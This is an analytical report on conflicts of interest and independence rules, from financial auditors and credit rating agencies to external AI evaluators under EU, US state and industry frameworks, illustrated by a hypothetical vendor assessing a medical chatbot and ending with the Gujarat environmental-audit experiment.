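The rating agencies' 10% limit is in SEC Rule 17g-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). It counts revenue from every kind of service, and unlike the EU's auditing rule, it bars an agency from issuing ratings for a client that reaches the limit. The SEC soon had to make exceptions, temporarily exempting two small agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, in 2008. A new agency may have only a few clients, so a strict cap on dependence can keep out competitors that would give clients more choice.

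### The line between feedback and advice

In 2009 the SEC banned rating agencies from rating a company or security after advising on how to obtain the desired rating. It was responding to complaints that agencies had told banks how to assemble structured debt and then rated that debt.

Under the ban, agencies can still explain a rating. An analyst may tell a bank that a pool has too many mortgages from one region to get the grade the bank wants, but may not recommend which mortgages to replace. The bank has to decide that itself, and the agency then runs the new pool through its model as if it were a new deal.

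Tarnside's work for Osier in March included both feedback and advice. A ban like the SEC's would have allowed Tarnside to give Osier the list of failed questions as feedback. But the rule that sends risky questions to a pharmacist was advice, so the ban would have prevented Tarnside from certifying the chatbot in September.

A bank can still adjust a pool of assets and resubmit it until it gets the rating it wants, much as an AI developer can keep testing versions of a model. The SEC accepted this because investors want securities with particular ratings, and a bank that couldn't make adjustments might create securities nobody would buy. It also thought that restricting rating agencies' explanations would make ratings less transparent.

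Several rating agencies asked the SEC to let them give advice through a separate subsidiary behind an information barrier. The SEC refused because the subsidiary would succeed only if its clients got the ratings they wanted, and the same owners would control both the subsidiary and the agency. Baghai and Becker's evidence from India supports this decision, since separate subsidiaries did not prevent generous ratings there.

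American credit rating agencies can still sell other services to the companies they rate, as long as they disclose the conflict of interest and have procedures to manage it. They can't let analysts negotiate fees. The SEC saw no compelling reason for analysts to do so, and worried that how a negotiation went would affect an analyst's opinion of the client. It extended the ban to people who design rating models, since they might hesitate to make a model stricter if that made fees harder to negotiate.

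Amendments in 2014 went further and barred a rating agency from issuing a rating if sales considerations had influenced anyone involved in deciding it. Small agencies can seek an exemption. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) later added an exemption from requirements to share information on certain foreign securities.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

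Other rules are meant to keep auditors from becoming too friendly with a client. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the partner who leads a client's audit and the partner who reviews it must leave those roles after five consecutive years. The Act alone would let them return after one year, but the SEC's rules require a five-year break.

An audit firm can keep the same client indefinitely in the United States. In the EU it normally has to leave after ten years, though a country can allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if it appoints joint auditors. The firm must then stay away for four years. Individual audit partners in the EU must rotate off after seven years and stay away for three.

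The cooling-off rule for job offers is narrower. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78j–1* summarises the American version, under which someone who worked on a company's audit may not become its chief executive, finance chief or equivalent within a year before the next audit starts. Without such a rule, auditors might go easy on a future employer, or the remaining audit team might defer to a former colleague who now runs the client's finances.

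Studies of partner rotation have produced conflicting results. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required them more often in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because someone else was about to check the work.

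*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data on American partners and found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's five years, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. The American result seems more relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley rule, though American firms work hard to prepare a partner's successor, which could hide both the benefit and the disruption of rotation.

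### Separating auditors from consultants in the same firm

Britain left the largest firms intact but tried to give their auditors separate management and incentives. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) began this "operational separation" after the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the audit regulator, published principles for it in 2020. They completed the transition in 2024.

The FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024) sets out the current principles. A board with a majority of independent members oversees the audit practice, and those members supervise partners' pay and promotion. The practice must earn at least 75% of its revenue from audit work. It pays market prices for help from the firm's other specialists and gets no fee or bonus for referring business to them. In the long run, audit partners' share of the profits should match what their practice contributes.

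These rules give an audit partner less reason to worry about a colleague's consulting contract. But the partners still share a brand and belong to a firm that earns money from both auditing and consulting. The SEC rejected information barriers for rating advice because of this kind of common ownership.

*What is Operational Separation?* (Centre for Public Interest Audit, 2026) reports that firms and the independent members of their audit boards thought the policy had improved culture and attention to quality. They were judging a system they ran or helped to supervise, and some board members warned against overstating their own influence. A more concrete benefit was that separate accounts showed high-quality auditing could pay for itself, and in some cases it did better financially than the rest of the firm. That weakens the argument that auditors need consulting income to survive, at least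 for firms of this size.

Audit quality has improved, according to the FRC's inspections, but the FRC was also changing its supervision and enforcement, and the firms were adopting a new quality standard. CPIA reports that inspection results also improved at other large firms, which did not have to separate. This suggests that much of the improvement had causes other than separation, although the comparison is imperfect because a few smaller firms copied parts of the policy.

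The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found sustained improvement at the largest firms, but FRC inspectors still found problems in areas including ethics and independence. The government had planned a legal power to force a full split, but it dropped the audit bill in January 2026, so operational separation remains voluntary.

EY had already tried to go further with Project Everest, a plan its leaders backed in September 2022 to turn most of its consulting business into a separate listed company. The independence rules would then no longer have stopped the consultants from selling services to companies that EY audited. EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American leadership withdrew support. A central dispute was how to divide the tax specialists, because the new company wanted to sell their advice and the auditors needed them to check clients' tax figures.

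Full separation would have given EY's auditors no share in future consulting profits. The dispute over tax experts shows one drawback of separation, since the auditors would have had to hire replacements or buy help from another firm. The partners' financial interests also complicated the deal, so its failure is poor evidence that separation can't work.

### What happened after the American ban

Comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of section 201, because too much else changed at once. The same Act created the PCAOB, made audit committees independent, put them in charge of hiring the auditor, and required audit partners to rotate and chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. Arthur Andersen also collapsed that year, so its clients needed new auditors, and the other firms had just seen a scandal destroy a competitor.

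Suppose 8% of companies restated their accounts before the reforms and 5% did so afterwards. The ban might have caused all of that drop or none of it. To estimate its effect, researchers need to compare companies that the ban affected to different degrees, but the differences they find may still have other causes. For example, a company that bought a lot of consulting in 2001 probably also got more attention from its directors and the press after Enron.

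In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality*, Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found some support for the restrictions. Before the Act, there were signs of weaker audits at some clients that bought more nonaudit services from their auditor the following year. This pattern largely disappeared after the Act. The results fit the idea that auditors had been lenient in the hope of winning work, and they help explain why studies of current fees often find no link to audit quality. But the study can't separate the effect of the ban from the effects of inspections or greater fear of punishment.

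The PCAOB's later restrictions on tax work provide a cleaner test, because they affected some companies much more than others. *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, 2016) compared the more affected companies with the less affected ones before and after the change. The more affected companies made larger cuts to the tax services they bought from their auditors, but their audits did not improve relative to those of the other companies.

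This is good evidence against extending bans to every service that looks suspicious, but much weaker evidence about the original list of banned services. Earlier studies had already found tax advice to be the least worrying service, so removing it is a poor test of what happens when an auditor stops designing a client's accounting system.

The evidence for inspections is stronger. Some governments would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often gave going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managed earnings.

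Countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways, but the result agrees with evidence from investors. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) compares companies that inspections began to affect at different times. Share prices responded more strongly to surprises in reported profits once the new oversight applied, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The ban applied to all these companies, so it can't easily explain why the response strengthened at different times.

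### Testing the European cap

The EU cap is hard to evaluate for similar reasons. The Regulation, which took effect in June 2016, also introduced the longer list of banned services and compulsory rotation of audit firms. For companies that report by calendar year, the first three full years under the new rules were 2017 to 2019. The cap therefore first applied to them in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted companies' finances and made it harder for auditors to visit them.

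A useful test would compare companies just above 70% before the cap with similar companies just below it, and follow both for several years. The results could still mislead if companies that expected to exceed the limit moved their consulting to another firm in 2018, before the cap formally applied.

The cap limits fees for other services relative to the audit fee. Most of the earlier accounting studies in Habib's analysis measured a similar ratio, and they found only a very weak link between it and poorer reporting. The cap is therefore likely to have too small an average effect to notice, unless it happens to restrict the few companies where the danger is greatest.

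The cap also does little about distraction. If every client of an audit office bought the maximum, other services would make up 70/170, or 41%, of the fees from those clients. Beardsley and colleagues found more restatements in American offices once that share reached about a quarter. Britain requires audit practices to earn 75% of their revenue from auditing, which happens to match that threshold, though CPIA calls the 75% figure arbitrary. The requirement also doesn't count revenue from consultants elsewhere in the firm.

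### Side effects

The bans cover only the companies that an accounting firm audits, so it can move its consulting to other companies. Suppose Deloitte audits one bank and advises a second, while EY audits the second and advises the first. Neither firm reviews its own work, which is an improvement. But both must still divide their best people between auditing and consulting, and each may hope to win the other's contract.

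Separating audits from other services can also waste what an auditor knows about a client. In the Korean data, auditors that sold a client more services needed fewer hours for its audit, with no sign of lower quality. British audit firms have told CPIA that the fee cap frustrates the companies they audit, which face higher costs and disruption when they can't use their auditor for closely related checks. A new firm has to learn the business first. The Accountant reported that respondents to an FRC consultation raised similar concerns about checks on companies' environmental reporting, but the FRC replied that the cap was a matter for the government.

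A large multinational may have only the Big Four to choose from. If one firm is its current auditor and two others provide services that its auditor isn't allowed to provide, only the fourth is free to take over. The company can end its contracts with those two, but some of the work must stop well before the new audit begins. Ho reports that one company's audit committee told Hohl in 2026 that independence rules had left it with no choice of auditor.

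Britain has tried to ease this problem. CPIA's *Audit and Corporate Governance Reform Bill Deliberations, 2025 Timeline* lists regulations from March 2025 that allow exemptions from the fee cap while a company seeks a new auditor. This seems sensible, because temporarily exceeding the cap does less harm than having only one bidder.

A market with fewer auditors isn't always worse. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small American auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The auditors that left were generally worse than those that stayed, and their former clients received stricter audits from the firms that replaced them. They probably left more because of the new inspections and their cost than because of the ban on services. Hohl said, in remarks reported by Starling Insights, that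 some firms with private equity owners have more recently stopped auditing listed companies because it was too expensive, but nobody has shown that these firms were worse than those that stayed.

### Breaches and penalties

Clear prohibitions still have to be enforced. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from designing financial reporting systems for the companies they audit. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay more than $7.9 million to settle SEC charges over 19 engagements with 15 audited companies. According to JD Supra, the central allegation was that PwC had made decisions about the design and introduction of software for a client's financial reporting.

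Rating agencies have broken the newer rules too. S&P paid $20 million in 2022 after the SEC found that its sales staff had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security. But the SEC could enforce the ban on sales influence without having to prove that the final rating was wrong.

American penalties have since fallen. *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC and PCAOB brought 39 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and that total sanctions fell from $52.2 million to $17.9 million. These figures cover every kind of violation. Both regulators had new leaders with different enforcement policies, so the drop in cases doesn't show that auditors behaved better.

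### The rules with the best evidence

Public inspection of auditors' work has the best evidence of any reform from this period, because researchers could compare auditors that faced inspection with auditors that didn't. Inspection makes leniency easier to discover, whatever its cause, though it isn't strictly an independence rule.

I think the strongest case among the independence rules is for narrow bans on a firm producing or designing something it will later judge. These bans address the clearest threat, and the Indian ratings show that disclosure and separate subsidiaries can leave much of the problem in place. But the benefit of the original American ban is unproven, and Lennox's results suggest that banning less dangerous services too may achieve nothing. Fee caps and rotation have weaker support. Operational separation may have helped, but firms that didn't have to adopt it also improved.

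## Rules and standards for AI evaluators

AI evaluation has its own rules, most of them adopted since 2022. They range from laws backed by large fines to an open letter that no company has to follow. The bans that apply to financial auditors and rating agencies don't cover vendors that test AI models.

### Audits of large online platforms

The most precise ban is in Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have met their duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks their services create. An AI developer has to comply only if it runs such a service.

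Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor may not have sold the platform any non-audit service "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell one in the 12 months after it. If an audit ran from March to August 2027, the auditor would have to avoid such sales from March 2026 to August 2028. A firm that audits the same platform every year can therefore never sell it related services. The Act also bans fees that depend on the audit's result and bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. The audit report must include a declaration of the auditor's interests.

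The word "related" makes this ban narrower than the EU's list for accountants. For instance, an auditor could run the platform's payroll, because payroll has nothing to do with the risks of the service. The ban deals well with self-review but less well with self-interest, since an auditor with a €10 million payroll contract would still be reluctant to lose the client. The Act's general requirement that auditors have no conflicts of interest might cover a contract of that size.

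The European Commission enforces the Act and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A careless auditor mainly risks its reputation, but the platform would pay the fine and so has a strong reason to check its auditor's other business.

### Certification of high-risk AI systems

Article 31 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. Article 31 relies on bans rather than disclosure to protect this independence. Notified bodies may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or do any other work that conflicts with their independence, particularly consultancy.

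Few developers will need a notified body, though, because most companies that build the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as software that screens job applicants, can check their own compliance. The Act requires outside certification mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. Osier's chatbot could need certification if regulators treated it as a medical device.

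The rules for notified bodies have applied since August 2025. The EU later postponed the duties of the developers that these bodies certify until December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities appoint and monitor the notified bodies and can withdraw their status.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

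The city's rules disqualify an auditor that has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify one that, during the audit, has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employment rule has no cooling-off period, so someone who had never worked on the tool could leave the vendor and start auditing the tool immediately. The rules don't name fees for other services as a financial interest, so an auditor could argue that it may sell the vendor unrelated services.

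New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These cases concerned compliance in general rather than auditors' independence, but if the department overlooks missing audits, it is unlikely to check closely who conducted the others.

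### US state laws on AI verifiers

In 2026 several American states passed laws on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and trustworthiness. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of where the law stood in October 2026.

| Law | Whom it covers | Must developers get an assessment? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
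| California SB 813 | Organisations that want the state to designate them as IVOs | No | They must demonstrate it to the Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors, who must register by 2029 | No | The state registry sets standards |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Up to five IVOs in a pilot scheme | No | The state selects the IVOs and sets the risk standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of those developers |

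Virginia also passed a law, but it only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and signed AB 1405 the same day. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates an auditor registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity that match existing AI safety laws. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 813 that would have covered audits of compliance with state law and assessments against "an advanced safety standard". The enacted version controls who may use the title of independent verification organization (IVO), but a developer can still hire a vendor without it.

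Connecticut encourages companies to take part in its pilot by letting those whose systems pass use the verification as evidence in civil cases. That could create demand for lenient verifiers, because a developer worried about lawsuits wants a pass more than it wants criticism. Limiting the pilot to five verifiers chosen by the state should help, since developers can't search the whole market for the most lenient firm.

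Only Illinois requires developers to have audits, and its independence rule depends largely on what "financially independent" means. An auditor that owns no shares in a developer could claim to meet that standard while selling the developer software every year. A stricter reading would exclude any auditor that would be hurt by losing the developer's payments. The law concerns catastrophic risks, so this question may never arise for a vendor that tests ordinary chatbots for bad medical advice.

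As of October 2026, there were also two federal proposals. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also have the government license IVOs, but would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. In the earlier example, the threat of an $80 million lawsuit made honesty the cheaper choice for Tarnside. Under the draft, a vendor that deliberately softened a report could probably still face such a lawsuit, but one that was merely careless or unconsciously biased would not. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that much bias is unconscious.

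An Ohio bill, HB 628, proposes a more direct remedy. The state's attorney general would license IVOs that are independent of the AI industry and could revoke a licence if that independence were compromised.

### External evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how they can comply. Developers that sign the code agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff.

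The code lets a developer go without an external evaluator in two main cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, one whose safety the developer has already established. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. The second exception is understandable when experts are scarce, but it also means that a stricter definition of independence could lead to fewer outside evaluations, because more searches would fail.

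The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, has been working on such a definition. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop in July 2026 at which the Office presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Experts from 19 organisations attended and generally liked the proposal, but asked for clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence.

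The AI Office published its report on the workshop in October. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change, and is not binding. The Office would use the scores when checking whether a developer had complied with the Act, so an evaluator with a poor score might suffer mainly by losing clients.

Scores are more flexible than bans, but their effect depends on how the Office combines them. If one vendor gets 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence, and another gets 6 for each, both average 6, even though the first might be selling the developer the safeguards it tests. A minimum score for independence would prevent expertise from making up for a serious conflict of interest.

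### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to handle AI risks. A company can have a good management system and still sell a chatbot that gives incorrect medication doses.

The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers the certification of management systems in general. Under that older standard, a certifier may not offer any consultancy on management systems. A certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits normally has to wait two years before certifying that client. Under these rules, a certifier could probably sell Osier ordinary software but could not write Osier's procedures for responding to dangerous answers.

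National accreditation bodies check certifiers against the standard and can withdraw their accreditation. However, vendors do not need accreditation to sell AI assessments, so they can avoid these rules by operating without the ISO label.

### AEF-1

Outside evaluators have also written rules for themselves. On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard applies to any evaluator that chooses to adopt it. The forum has twelve members, and Transluce chairs it.

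Two of its conditions matter most for double roles. Section 2.2 requires that the company whose system is being evaluated did not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. Under the accompanying checklist, it must disclose, for example, any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in it and any evaluation staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

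AEF-1 therefore bans control and requires disclosure of most other ties. A vendor that earned 5% of its income from selling Osier a tool would have to disclose this but could still assess Osier. If the share were 60%, a critic could reasonably argue that Osier had financial control of the vendor. Evaluators complete the checklist themselves, so in practice their readers have to judge whether the answers are good enough. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters.

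### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Joe Bak-Coleman published two critical posts about the forum in late 2026. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

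Some people involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's second post criticizes that document for five weaknesses, using the example of a fictional evaluator who has given his shares in an AI company to his sister, depends on a donor who invested in the company, and accepts a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this.

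The most convincing criticism of the checklist is that it overlooks past and future employment. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or its competitors, so it misses someone who left last month, recently finished consulting for the developer, or hopes to start there next month. METR accurately answered "No" to this question in its assessment of Anthropic, although it also disclosed one evaluator's job talks with the company.

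Bak-Coleman gives two further examples. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and contributed to that model's system card. A contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, had recently worked there, and the report's checklist didn't mention that job. Section 2.4's general wording about potential conflicts arguably covers both cases but leaves the evaluator to decide which old ties count. The journal *PNAS* avoids this problem by asking authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could add a similar question with little downside, since having to disclose an old job doesn't stop anyone from working.

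The second criticism is that section 2.2 bans control by the developer but not by its competitors, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaching that section. This gap is real, but a single phrase could close it, as in the AI Act's rules for notified bodies. Bak-Coleman's example, Goodfire's work at OpenAI, is weaker because Anthropic's investment in Goodfire doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has any control over the company. A ban on competitor control might not cover that arrangement, though AEF-1 would still require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic has kept it.

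American heart associations have a more useful rule for minority stakes and similar ties. When they write medical guidelines, an expert with links to a company whose product competes with one under review may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a specialist with a conflict of interest help design tests while others write the conclusions.

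Bak-Coleman's third complaint is that AEF-1 is too relaxed about family, friends and colleagues. In the invented example, the sister's shares could plainly influence her brother, and section 2.4 would require him to disclose them if he considered them a relevant conflict. But people tend to underestimate how much such ties affect them, so a specific question would be safer. Friendships are harder to record on a form. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, along with similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Even an evaluator who listed every friend in the industry would still share those ideas.

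The fourth criticism is that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a present evaluation. This is true of any code that binds only evaluators, because the developer decides whom to invite back. The evaluator can at least disclose to readers that it hopes to return.

Evaluators don't have to disclose their donors' investments in AI companies. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. Either step would reduce the donor's or employee's personal gain, but it might not satisfy the test in METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading the full details. Bak-Coleman thinks the public would trust an environmental group less if oil investors had funded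 it in this way.

METR's policy is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, and is broader than the AEF-1 checklist because it isn't limited to a fixed list of ties. Transluce also has a separate independence policy. The evaluators' best defence is therefore that AEF-1 is a minimum that some of them exceed. But a hospital or legislator who sees a completed AEF-1 checklist may not realise how little AEF-1 requires on past jobs and donors.

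### The September 2026 open letter

The forum's later open letter is stricter about business ties. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is addressed to the companies that build the most advanced models. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as several people who run evaluation organisations. They set three minimum conditions for the independence of embedded evaluators:

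- AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them.
- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The second condition is much stricter than AEF-1, which would let a vendor keep such business as long as it disclosed it. The letter also asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate other conflicts. It doesn't define "significant", though. Suppose Tarnside has annual revenue of $40 million and sells Osier a monitoring tool for $2 million, 5% of the total. Tarnside might call that insignificant, but a reader might disagree after learning that the tool accounted for half of Tarnside's profit.

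A contract's size is also a poor guide to the risk of self-review. A $50,000 contract to design Osier's safety filter would hardly affect Tarnside's finances, but Tarnside would be judging its own work if it later assessed the filter. The Digital Services Act handles this case better than the open letter does, because its test is whether the other service relates to the audit. The open letter handles large contracts for unrelated work better. A rule that used both tests would catch more of the serious conflicts than either does alone.

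The wording also doesn't specify which customers count. "Them" seems to refer to AI developers in general, so a vendor that sold software to Anthropic might be ineligible to work inside OpenAI. That reading would reduce conflicts between rivals, but it could exclude most commercial vendors, because developers are their natural customers.

The letter also asks developers to protect evaluators from retaliation. It mentions lawsuits and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It doesn't specifically mention a refusal to renew access, the threat that Bak-Coleman thought AEF-1 couldn't address.

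No authority enforces the letter. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that someone still needs to standardise, codify and enforce such conditions. A developer that ignores the letter risks public criticism, and some evaluators might refuse to work there.

### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers and embedded evaluators agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before a review begins. Otherwise a developer could restrict access after the first worrying result. They also warn that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the assessment.

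OpenAI published its own expectations on 22 September 2026, four days after the open letter. The document lists areas for outside assessment and seven principles for the work, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI says assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

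The protocols that OpenAI announced in November for its four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods can address different problems. If an assessor's employee has to wait a year before joining OpenAI, the hope of a job there will have less influence on the report, but the vendor could still sell OpenAI a monitoring contract. If the vendor itself has to wait a year before selling OpenAI a product, the period works more like the ban in the Digital Services Act.

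OpenAI accepted Apollo Research and Goodfire, which both have products to sell, so it doesn't exclude every vendor that has one. The open letter wouldn't necessarily rule out either arrangement, because a vendor can sell a product without having OpenAI as a significant customer.

The assessors have some ways to enforce their terms. Transluce can take a disagreement about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and has already complained publicly about its pilot's scope. These rights only help an assessor that wants to speak, and its own business may give it a reason to keep quiet.

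Anthropic's terms for METR also protect what METR can say, since Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions but can't veto a report. METR's own policy has to cover staff conflicts of interest, such as the job talks. This arrangement relies heavily on METR's honesty, which is less worrying for a non-profit that disclosed those talks than it would be for a commercial vendor.

Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has also joined with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation practice. If that practice evaluated Anthropic from the inside, the partnership would probably count as other significant business under the open letter. The partnership would be harder to object to if the practice evaluated only Accenture's other clients, such as a bank that had bought a chatbot, although the bank might well want to know if Anthropic had supplied the model.

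### A monitoring tool under each set of rules

Suppose Osier pays Tarnside $2 million a year for a monitoring tool that flags dangerous answers while patients use the chatbot. Osier then hires Tarnside to assess whether Osier's safeguards work. Tarnside would be judging its own product and could lose the contract if it found that the safeguards didn't work. The table assumes that Osier is the kind of company each rule covers.

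| Rule | Would it forbid the assessment? | Who could act on a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, because the tool relates to what Tarnside would audit | European Commission, against Osier |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Very probably, because supplying a safeguard conflicts with certifying it | The national authority that appointed Tarnside |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Only if Tarnside helped to develop or distribute the hiring tool, or the contract counts as a financial interest | City consumer and worker department |
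| Illinois SB 315 | It depends on the meaning of "financially independent" | State authorities |
| California SB 813 | It could put Tarnside's IVO status at risk, but Osier may use a vendor without that status | Government Operations Agency |
| EU code of practice | Probably not outright, but Tarnside might not count as independent | AI Office, against Osier |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Only if Tarnside also helped to set up Osier's management system | Accreditation body |
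| AEF-1 | No, unless the contract gave Osier control, but Tarnside would have to disclose it | Nobody beyond Tarnside's readers |
| September open letter | Yes, if $2 million is significant | Nobody |
| OpenAI's protocols | Not automatically, though they provide for disclosure and cooling-off periods | The developer |

The two clearest legal bans apply to large platforms and certified high-risk systems. The assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic invite usually fall under neither. Of the rules in the table, only an unenforceable letter would clearly bar a vendor with a large monitoring contract from doing them.

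Tarnside could also try to avoid the bans by selling the tool through a sister company. The 12-month rule in the Digital Services Act covers sales to a platform's affiliates but doesn't mention sales by the auditor's affiliates, so the Commission would have to rely on the general ban on conflicts of interest. The open letter, which refers to evaluation "organizations", has the same gap. EU accounting law is clearer because its bans extend to the other firms in an auditor's network.

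Illinois could change AI vendors' position soonest, because its audits are compulsory and will cover the largest developers from 2028. A vendor in Tarnside's position will have to choose between the monitoring contract and the audit if "financially independent" excludes significant suppliers, but can keep both if the term excludes only shareholders.

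## Having someone else choose and pay the evaluator

Under most of the rules for AI evaluators, developers still choose and pay their own evaluators. A law could forbid Tarnside from selling Osier a monitoring tool, but Tarnside would still want Osier to hire it again next year. A more drastic remedy is for someone else to choose the evaluator, pay it, or both. The best evidence that this can work comes from factories in western India.

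### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, a plant hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

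In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered these audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

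The researchers and the pollution board then tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there in 2009 and 2010:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Central payment: a common pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
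- Repeat checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system, which let the researchers compare auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

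Auditors reported that 7% of the ordinary plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was about 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. Under the new system, this gap fell to about 5 points.

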